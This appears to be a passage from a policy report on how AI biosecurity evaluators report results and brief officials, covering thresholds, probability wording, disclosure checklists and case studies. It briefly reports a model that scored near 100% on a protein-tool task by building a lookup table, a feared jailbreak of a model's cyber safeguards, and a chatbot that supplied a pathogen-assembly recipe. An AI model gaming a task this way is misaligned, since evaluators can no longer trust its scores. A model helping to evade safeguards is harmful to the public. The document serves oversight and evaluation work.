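Small gains between successive models also add up. Across four OpenAI models released between April and November 2026, scores on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) rose by about nine points in total, though no single step was larger than about four. Other developers also compare new models with earlier ones. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6, then said that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7. McCaslin and colleagues warn of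 this "ratcheting" effect, in which comparisons between models hide a worrying absolute level. Evaluators can counter it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as human experts or a model from two years earlier.

### Comparing thresholds, and saying how far past them a model is

Even the names of the thresholds can mislead readers. Google DeepMind calls its biological threshold a Critical Capability Level, but Anterola and colleagues match it with the lower thresholds at the other two companies.

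| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Critical |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | CB-2 |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level, with an earlier alert threshold | None published |

A Google model "below Critical" has not reached the company's only biological risk level, but an OpenAI model "below Critical" may be well past High, the company's lower level. According to Marshall and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reached Google's alert threshold but not the Critical level.

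"Catastrophic" also means different things in different documents. California's SB-53 covers risks that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in damage. CB-2 concerns damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A legislator who hears that a model falls short of a company's catastrophic threshold could wrongly assume that it also falls short of the law's.

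Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies and a shared way to measure it. Each company could still set stricter thresholds. For biology, experts would estimate how much a model improves an attacker's chances at the stages that now hold attackers back, and many computer simulations would combine their estimates. A model would cross the line if, for example, its help at least doubled the attacker's overall chance of success in about one simulation in ten or more (the 90th percentile).

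This would make "cannot rule out" much more precise, because officials would know which effect the experts had in mind and how likely they thought it was. The proposal isn't ready to use, since nobody has collected the estimates, and sophisticated modern attacks are too rare to check them against. Anterola and colleagues say the field also lacks a test that covers the whole route to an attack, has the support of several companies and is still hard enough for the leading models.

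Until then, evaluators can at least report how close a result was to the company's own threshold. In Anthropic's expert trials, the uplift ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, against a threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. Describing both results only as "below the threshold" hides how close the second was. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and the samples were small, so another trial could easily have put Opus 4.5 above the threshold. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by labeling some results as below the threshold but near it.

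A reader who knows the margin between a model's score and a cutoff can tell how easily a second test might reverse the result. The margin does not measure danger, so a model five points past the cutoff on a written test isn't 5% more dangerous. Sometimes there is no margin to report. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires "a compelling argument" that the likelihood of catastrophic harm has not significantly increased, and does not list test results that would show a threshold had been crossed.

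### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence analysts have worked for decades on how to express probability in words. In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the CIA's estimates office, later recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about a 65% chance of an attack, but a State Department official had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what probability they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

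The United States now ties words for probability, such as "likely", to numbers in Intelligence Community Directive 203, its standards for intelligence analysts. British analysts use a similar scale, the probability yardstick.

| Directive 203 | Range | British yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
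| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

Both systems treat confidence separately from likelihood. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, while confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. You can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. You might also give a 50% chance that a stranger owns a bicycle, but with low confidence, and asking them could change your estimate completely.

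Directive 203 tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Many people would take "We have low confidence that an attack is unlikely," for example, to mean that an attack is likely. An evaluator following the directive might write: "This model is unlikely (20–45%) to materially help a novice. Our confidence in this estimate is low because nobody has tested how novices perform with the model."

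Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. In a survey experiment, each part separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. The third part is especially useful to an executive. She may want to wait if a three-day test could change the estimate, but has little reason to if nothing would change it for a year.

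### What readers make of probability words

Defining each word doesn't help readers much if they have to look up the definition. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this online with 924 people, who read statements that used the words in Directive 203. One group had no guide. Other groups could open a table of the probability ranges in a new window, see the range by moving the mouse over the word, or read it in brackets beside the word.

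Only the bracketed ranges helped substantially. With them, readers' interpretations matched the directive 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% for readers who had no guide. A glossary at the back of a report may therefore do little good.

Readers also tend to take probability words as closer to 50% than the writer intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found this when they gave sentences from the UN climate panel's reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Adding numerical ranges brought people's interpretations closer to the intended ones. If the same happens with biological evaluations, an official told that serious uplift is "very unlikely" may worry more than the evaluator does, while one told that it is "very likely" may worry less.

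Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, asked national security professionals to assess hypothetical decisions using probabilities given in words or numbers. Those given numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information, contrary to some analysts' fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless by making guesses look precise. When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, however, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the weaker estimators. This suggests that evaluators should give officials numbers, but should also train the people who estimate them and track their accuracy.

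None of these experiments tested briefings about AI and biology. A minister discussing a paper with advisers may also do better than someone reading single sentences online. Still, the advice to put the range beside the word takes almost no effort to follow.

AI evaluators mostly don't use such scales. Their reports use phrases such as "modest" and "less clear" without attaching ranges to them. Some of their wording informally separates likelihood from confidence. For example, SecureBio described GPT-5.5's performance on multi-step computing tasks as "strong albeit less conclusive" than its performance on written questions, where "strong" describes how well the model did and "less conclusive" describes the quality of the evidence. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends reporting uncertainty, limitations and possible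 sources of error, along with the purpose of the evaluation and the configuration tested.

Evaluators often report confidence intervals, but these describe only the uncertainty in a test score. The narrow margin around GPT-5.5's VCT score, for example, does not show how confident anyone should be that the model would help an attacker.

The best objection to using probabilities in this field is that attacks are too rare for anyone to check forecasts about them. An evaluator can partly answer this objection by forecasting results that can be checked. She could estimate the chance that a version of the model without refusals would exceed a certain score, or that a later laboratory trial would show a doubling of novices' success. After comparing twenty such forecasts with the results, officials would have some idea of how far to trust her.

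### STREAM and the three system cards

Careful wording is of limited use if the report leaves out the facts behind it. STREAM is a checklist of 28 items that a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its six groups cover:

- the threat that the test is meant to represent
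- how the evaluator built and marked it
- which version of the model took it, and with what effort to draw out its best performance
- the results and their uncertainty
- how humans did, or another basis for comparison
- how the developer interpreted the results

The last group of items matters most to a decision-maker. A developer should tie its conclusion to specific evidence and say what results would have changed that conclusion. It should also predict how the model's performance may improve in the next few months, state how long staff had to consider the results before release, and report any notable disagreement about what the results meant. Each item earns one point if the report meets it fully and half a point if partly.

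STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could get full marks for a poor test that it described honestly, so a high grade doesn't mean the model is safe. The information must also be in the system card itself. If the expert score appears only in the original paper about a test, the developer gets no credit for it, because a busy reader won't look for it there.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies STREAM to system cards from spring 2025. Three people who helped write STREAM did the grading. For most tests, two of them graded the report independently, then all three settled disagreements and asked the companies for comments. These are the results for items that a card met at least in part.

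| System card | Test | Items met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Troubleshooting of laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

Seven of the items went unmet in every card, for every test. No card included an example question, full details of how the developer had drawn out the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what would have disproved its conclusions about capability. But most of the other items appeared in at least one card, so the companies could have improved their reports by adopting one another's practices.

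The missing details could change a reader's conclusion. In the o3 system card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an early version of VCT, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model chose a single answer. In SecureBio's stricter format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the published scores did not show.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro card compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When the graders added human scores to the chart, they found that the model had outscored experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because their VCT score came from the harder format. Even so, the original chart showed readers that Google's models were improving but not that this one already matched experts.

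The companies couldn't have followed STREAM, because it didn't exist when they published these cards. The graders had helped write the standard, and they say others could reasonably grade some items differently. They chose some of the most detailed cards at the time, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse.

Nobody seems to have published a similar grading of the 2026 cards. The nearest later comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025), records which details developers gave, such as human baselines and rule-out thresholds, but does not use STREAM's marks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card shows some progress, since it gives indicative thresholds for its biological tests, which makes it easier to see what result would have mattered. But the commentator thezvi complained that no outsider could tell what would have reversed Anthropic's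 CB-2 decision in November 2026, and all three cards had failed the item covering this in 2025.

A later checklist, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), covers all kinds of AI tests and adds questions about who saw the results and when, whether anyone restricted publication, and whether the evaluator ran tests that it never reported. The last question matters because three reassuring results in a briefing are weaker evidence if the evaluator ran ten tests and left out the other seven.

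### What can be public

Some omissions are deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what its member companies think evaluators can safely share, and with whom.

| Audience | What they should generally receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the models tested, general methods, the main findings, the limitations and a harmless example question |
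| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation and an outline of any changes that made the model perform better |
| Those responsible for managing the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

The results can move an item from one tier to another. For instance, an evaluator would normally name the model, but not if the name would direct attackers to a weakness that its developer hasn't fixed. Some experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a capability. Openness lets outsiders check the claim, and there is probably less hazardous material to reveal. If a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

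The public may therefore get the least evidence about the most capable models. Withholding evidence is defensible when it would help an attacker, but a company could use the same rule to hide a weak argument. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details without losing marks only if it shows them to an independent body, such as a state institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Readers then don't have to rely on the developer alone. The outside body also has to be free to disagree. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve companies' safety frameworks and found that none committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

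An official in a relevant agency can often ask for the second tier, and sometimes the third. A legislator, or a hospital buying a model, usually can't. The versions for the two audiences can differ in detail, but they should give the same judgement.

### The same results, briefed badly and well

In this invented example, a company already sells Model A and wants to offer Model B to the public in June. An outside evaluator has five days to test a pre-release version of Model B. The filters are off but the trained refusals remain in every row except the last.

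| Measure | Model A | Model B | Human specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory questions answered correctly, out of 200 | 101 | 100 | – |
| Laboratory questions refused, out of 200 | 6 | 24 | – |
| Score with refusals left out | 52% | 57% | 24% (30 people) |
| Successful runs on protein-design tasks | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Hazardous requests refused with all safeguards on | 230 of 250 | 240 of 250 | – |

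A hurried adviser writes this:

> Model B is now well above expert level in biology, and its ability to design proteins has risen by 50%. Experts cannot rule out that it would enable a biological attack. However, its safeguards stop 96% of attempts, so the overall risk is modest and release can go ahead with caution.

The paragraph is misleading, even though both percentages come from the table. The 50% increase is from six successful runs to nine, out of 20 each. That gap of 15 percentage points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 96% comes from a fixed list of requests, and nobody tried to get round the safeguards as a real attacker would. The phrase "cannot rule out" isn't based on any test that could have ruled something out. The last sentence goes from a result to a judgement of risk and then to a recommendation, without attributing either to anyone.

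The evaluator could write this instead:

> This assessment is for the decision on whether to offer Model B to the public in June. The evaluators judge it unlikely (20–45%) that Model B would give a novice materially more practical help than Model A, which the company already sells. Their confidence is low, because nobody has tested people working with the model and the evaluators had no version without refusals. They tested a pre-release version of Model B for five days with its filters off and its trained refusals on. It answered 100 of 200 written laboratory questions correctly and refused 24. Under the same settings, Model A answered 101 correctly and refused 6. Both models scored more than twice as high as the 30 specialists. Model B also succeeded in more protein-design runs (9 of 20, against 6 of 20), but there were too few runs to show a real difference. With all safeguards on, Model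 B refused 240 of 250 hazardous requests, ten more than Model A. The evaluators did not try to bypass the safeguards or estimate the likelihood of an attack. They would revise their judgement if a version without refusals answered at least 120 of the 200 questions correctly. They recommend running this test, which takes three days, before the company decides.

If Model B could answer all 24 of the questions it refused, it would get 124 right, which is above the mark of 120. Its refusals may therefore be hiding a real improvement over Model A. The executive had no reason to suspect this from the adviser's paragraph, but she can learn from the evaluator's how to check.

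The 20–45% range is only an opinion, and another evaluator with the same table might say 50%. But the two evaluators would then know that they disagreed and could discuss why, whereas they might both have signed a paragraph that said "modest". The range also has a definite baseline, so a security official who wants to know how Model B compares with the internet alone can see that the evaluators haven't answered his question.

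The better version is several times as long, and some executives will read only the first few lines, so the decision, the judgement and the confidence come first. If the evaluator has to shorten it, she can move most of the scores to an annex, but she should keep the recommendation to run the three-day test.

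## How briefings are given and what follows from them

Before preparing a briefing, an evaluator needs to know what the recipient has the power to do. The evaluator who wrote the paragraph about Model B was writing for one executive with a decision to make by June. A legislator could read the same paragraph and find nothing to act on, because legislators don't decide which models go on sale.

| Audience | What they decide | What an evaluator can show them | When it is useful |
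|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Whether to release a model, delay it or add safeguards | Everything, including specific weaknesses | Within days, while there is time to change the model |
| Security officials | How serious the threat is, which defences to build, whether to control exports | Threat models and detailed methods, with the most hazardous parts only for those who need them | Before release, if the developer agrees |
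| Legislators | Laws, budgets and oversight | The main findings, their limitations and a harmless example, with more in a closed session | When a bill or budget is under discussion |
| Regulators | Whether a developer has met its legal duties | The full report in confidence, plus any tests the regulator can run itself | Whenever the law requires a report, or during an investigation |

Executives can use interim results, as OpenAI did with those SecureBio sent on GPT-6.2 Astra. Legislators get little from an interim score, because the company may have replaced the model before the committee meets. They would learn more from how scores have changed over two years. Security officials need results for all the leading models, including open-weight ones, since an attacker can choose whichever is most helpful. Regulators need evidence that will survive a challenge from the developer's lawyers, so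 exact records of versions and settings matter more to them than to anyone else.

### Briefings on the public record

Evaluators rarely publish what they tell officials. Mueller and Donoughe list three briefings that SecureBio gave in 2025. One, for national security officials, covered the capabilities of the leading models. The second was for an advisory committee of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The third was for staff at CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, who were working on biological standards. Mueller and Donoughe do not describe what the officials heard or what they did afterwards.

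Those audiences probably needed different things from the same tests. Someone who writes export rules wants to know whether an American model gives a foreign user anything he couldn't get from downloadable weights. CAISI's staff need to know how to build and score a test, which wouldn't interest the export committee much.

Developers also brief officials. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at its headquarters in July 2025. In the summer of 2026 it held a series of briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies. It also wants officials to use Rosalind, its model for life scientists, in biological defence. Because officials are hearing about the danger from a company that has a product to offer them, they have good reason to hear from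 an outside evaluator as well.

#### The House hearing

On 17 December 2025, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI and biology. Mueller and Donoughe claim that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was "referenced throughout", but the written record supports only a weaker claim. *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (Pannu, 2025) names the test once in the body of the statement. The committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* quotes three exchanges between members and witnesses, none of which mentions VCT. It may have come up in other testimony or elsewhere in the hearing, but nothing in these documents suggests that members discussed virology scores at length.

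Pannu, a doctor and biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that some models "now outperform expert virologists" on the test. This is accurate, but she gave neither the models' scores nor the experts'. She was more helpful when she listed tests on which models still did badly, because a legislator who hears only about the successes can't tell how much models have left to learn. For example, she reported that results on BixBench, which covers computational biology, showed the leading models were still far from working as an autonomous colleague.

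The members focused on other subjects. The committee's senior Democrat, Pallone (2025), talked about health insurance in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*. In a statement with the same title, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Clarke (2025), argued that the administration's cuts had left the country less prepared for any pandemic, whether natural or made with AI. In the published exchanges, Republicans asked about AI's benefits, early warning signs and the screening of DNA orders.

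Only one of Pannu's five recommendations was about tracking language models with benchmarks. Another was a law requiring gene synthesis suppliers to check orders and customers. Legislators can act on that without knowing which model currently leads or how to read its score. On 5 November 2026, the White House published a screening policy, about fifteen months after President Trump's deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), anyone with federal life-science funding must now buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

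The Congressional Research Service writes neutral summaries for members of Congress, and more members will probably read its summary on AI and biology than attended the hearing. The summary explains that AI can increase a person's biological knowledge or skills, and that a design from an AI model may not work when someone makes it. It contains no test scores. Leaving them out is defensible because scores go out of date quickly, but without them members can't tell how strong the evidence is.

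#### Demonstrations

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, took a black box onto the White House grounds. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

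A second account supports this one. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got the instructions from ChatGPT and filled the tubes. A colleague, whom Bloomberg identifies, then took the box to a White House meeting on biological risks. Together, the two accounts give good reason to believe the demonstration took place.

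The box of tubes proved only that a genetic engineer with a chatbot had collected the parts. It didn't show whether he needed the chatbot, or whether a novice would have got as far. The parts were also unassembled, and two years later the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial found assembling DNA much harder than the organisers had expected.

Other demonstrations have reached more people. *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app that its makers demonstrated in about two dozen private sessions for lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials. Some officials have tested chatbots themselves. Business Insider's *Biden's cabinet wants to know if ChatGPT can make a bioweapon* (2023) relays a report that one cabinet member asked the chatbot whether it knew how to make a bioweapon. A refusal would have been evidence only about one product's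 safeguards on one day, and the cabinet member would have needed a virologist to judge an answer.

### Where state evaluators report

A state institute is already part of the government, so it doesn't have to ask for a meeting with a minister as a non-profit does. The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, within its science department. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute can do that only if its warnings reach ministers early.

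Ministers have since moved AI closer to the centre of government. In the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, says AI now has a place at the Cabinet table. He works with a new AI Taskforce in the Prime Minister's office, chaired by Lord Vallance. An urgent finding could therefore go up through the minister or to the taskforce. Having two routes makes a warning less likely to get stuck, but each office may assume the other is dealing with it.

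In the United States, CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Its findings go up to the Commerce Secretary, who also oversees export controls, so a finding can quickly lead to an order restricting a model. But the secretary is also responsible for promoting American business, and may be slow to act against a successful exporter.

CAISI depends on AI companies for much of what it knows. Pannu told Congress that no federal law requires them to report their safety tests to CAISI. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the current system as voluntary consultation between companies and officials, and reports growing calls for a compulsory review.

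CAISI also needs biological and intelligence expertise from other departments. CSIS, a Washington policy institute, recommends in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that CAISI use the TRAINS Taskforce, a group drawn from several agencies, to help test specialist biological AI tools. Under a July 2026 policy, the White House science office will also convene agencies to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

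#### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation. According to the government's text, republished in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the Lab will start by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, so it will not begin as an evaluator of AI models. It will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and will work with the national agencies for public health, animal health and defence science.

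The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly in credits for using their models. The Lab is part of a £165 million national initiative, according to Hindustan Times. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the other £65 million is for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and that the AI Security Institute is to receive an extra £120 million.

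In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) sees a strategy of creating new institutions outside government departments. This could give ministers two useful sources of advice. The AI Security Institute can explain what a model does in tests, while the Lab should know how quickly the country could detect an outbreak or make a vaccine. Up to two-thirds of the Lab's launch funding comes from two companies whose models create some of the risk. That matters little while the Lab works on detection and vaccines, but it would be a serious conflict of interest if ministers asked the Lab whether one of those models was safe to release.

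### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government restricted a leading model within days of its release. The reason was cybersecurity, not biology, but the case shows how officials decided about a model when they had very little time.

Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards on its hacking abilities, and officials feared that users could get round them. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for something it could otherwise do freely. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5.

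Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply with the order about foreigners. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains that the company could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives Anthropic's account of what officials knew. The concern was a possible jailbreak that would let users do certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. SecureBio also reports that officials raised their concerns in informal, back-channel talks, though they may have had evidence they were unwilling to share. If there was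 no written case, neither the company nor an outside evaluator could check the government's claim before the order took effect.

Lawyers also had doubts about the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of export law and questions whether the government can dictate who uses an AI system. The Commerce Department first allowed release to certain trusted partners and later lifted the restrictions, but kept the right to reimpose them.

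Ninety minutes is enough to check whether a jailbreak works if someone hands over the prompt. For a biological jailbreak, officials would also need to know how much the jailbroken model could help an attacker. Specialists need days to judge that from the model's answers, and a laboratory trial takes months. Officials would therefore have to rely on evidence collected beforehand, such as test results for a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

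### What SecureBio proposes

SecureBio fears a similar scramble over biology, where officials may not even agree on what counts as dangerous. It has three proposals for preparing.

The proposal would have the federal government require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses. Developers would get some protection from lawsuits if they submitted their models and dealt with the risks found in testing. Since the government is a large customer, many companies would have a reason to agree. The requirement would not cover developers with no federal business, and the legal protection could reward a company for passing an easy test.

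SecureBio also wants evaluators to run standard tests with the same settings, so that scores can be compared across models. Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI products and give a seal of approval to those that pass. Those bodies would have to replace tests once models scored near the maximum, and a seal would show that a product had passed without showing how uncertain the result was.

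The remaining proposal is to withhold advanced biological capabilities by default from users whose identity hasn't been verified. This might have given officials a milder option in June. If Anthropic had already verified its customers, the government could have let vetted ones keep their access while it investigated. But verification can't limit who uses a model whose weights are public.

The proposals would also help SecureBio, which sells tests and names one of its own, BioTIER, as an example evaluators could use. Better tests would not have settled in June who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold or what should happen next, and SecureBio acknowledges that someone would still have to decide both.

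### Difficulties with briefings

Officials often have to trust claims that nobody outside the briefing can check. Secrecy can also keep evidence from their advisers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the staff who have covered biosecurity for the White House included a junior fellow without a security clearance, who could not have seen classified findings. An evaluator can reduce the problem by removing the hazardous details, leaving the reasoning, and asking a second specialist with clearance to check what was removed.

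Demonstrations are persuasive partly because the audience doesn't see the failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a usable answer in one attempt out of ten. Someone who tries 20 times before the meeting has an 88% chance of getting at least one success to show (1 − 0.9²⁰), and a minister who sees only that success may think the chatbot nearly always works. Still, one success is enough to refute a claim that the task is impossible, and a minister who has seen a demonstration may be more willing to read the report. The presenter should disclose who did the work, how many attempts it took and how far the same person could get with a search engine.

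Evaluators who brief officials may also have commercial interests. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023), Casagrande told a Senate forum that Gryphon Scientific had been working with AI developers since February 2023. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureBio briefed CAISI's staff and holds a CAISI contract. SecureBio also says it belongs to the group supplying tests to the European Commission, along with Nemesys Insights, a consultancy that worked on studies for Amazon and Reflection AI.

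Few people can run these tests, though, and those who can are usually the best placed to explain them. A commercial interest doesn't make a warning insincere. Casagrande said in Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* that the models were much more capable than he had thought. An evaluator who sells tests gains if officials are worried, but one who needs a developer's permission to test its next model has an incentive to be gentle, and there is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

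Evaluators should at least declare such interests at the start. Casagrande described his firm's work for developers in the statement itself. *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025), the slides for a talk to California legislators, opens with the heading "Personal history/bias". Officials can also get a second opinion from a specialist who has no contract with either side, though one may be hard to find.

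That is hard without specialist staff. According to former officials, up to 30 people at the White House worked on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, and at times since then nobody there has done so full time. Besides the junior fellow, the people filling in have included a part-timer from RAND, two CIA staff members with little expertise in the field, and an Air Force doctor. A White House official replied that the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing" but did not address questions about staffing.

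Some of the missing expertise is now outside government. In an interview published by RAND (2026), Steph Guerra says that before moving to RAND she worked at NIST, where she built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks. Officials can still ask for her advice, and consulting a specialist for an afternoon costs much less than employing a team of 30. But a permanent team can warn officials about problems they wouldn't think to ask a specialist about.

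### Whether briefings improve decisions

Very little published evidence shows whether officials make better decisions after a briefing. Organisations that brief officials mostly report how many briefings or demonstrations they have given. The clearest example of an outside finding leading to a change is the repair of GPT-6.2 Astra, which resulted from a report to the developer rather than a briefing to officials.

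Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey shows that this worry is widespread among people who advise governments, but not whether briefings caused it or whether the experts are right.

Researchers could test briefings directly by inventing results for a model, as in the Model B example, and randomly assigning officials to receive a demonstration, a table of scores or a written judgement with its probability range. They would then count how many in each group noticed that one more test could reverse the conclusion. Earlier experiments on probability wording show that national security professionals will take part in such studies.

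Real decisions are harder to study because nobody can see what an official would have done without the briefing. The official could at least write down her intended decision and her estimate of the risk before and after the meeting, which would take her about five minutes. A year later, someone could check whether the change was in the right direction.

### Questions to ask the evaluator

Each of these questions would have exposed a mistake or a gap in a real case. An official with time for only one should probably ask what result would have changed the evaluator's conclusion, because an evaluator who can't answer may have decided before running the test.

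| Question | What went wrong in a known case |
|---|---|
| Which version did you test, and is it the one I am deciding about? | Filters hid the fact that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing one hazardous task |
| How often did the model refuse, and how did you count that? | GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights but scored 78.3% and 63.3% on one test |
| Who got this result, and after how many attempts? | A genetic engineer, not a novice, filled the box that Casagrande took to the White House |
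| What could the same people do without the model? | Reflection AI concluded that its model gave novices no material uplift, from a trial in which everyone used AI |
| Did you test the models you are comparing in the same way? | GPT-6 Astra had a web search on one test and the comparison models did not |
| Did anyone examine what the model produced, as well as its score? | GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% for rebuilding a protein tool when it had only made a lookup table |
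| How large an effect could your study have missed? | Active Site's trial found no significant difference but had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds |
| What result would have changed your conclusion? | None of the three system cards that graders examined in 2025 gave a concrete answer |
| What have you left out, and who has checked it? | OpenAI published two pandemic experts' conclusion about GPT-6.2 Astra but not their questions or its answers |
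| Who pays you, and who could have stopped you telling me this? | Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level of access need the company's approval to publish |
| What could you find out before I have to decide? | Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply with the order on Fable 5, and said it had seen no detailed written case |
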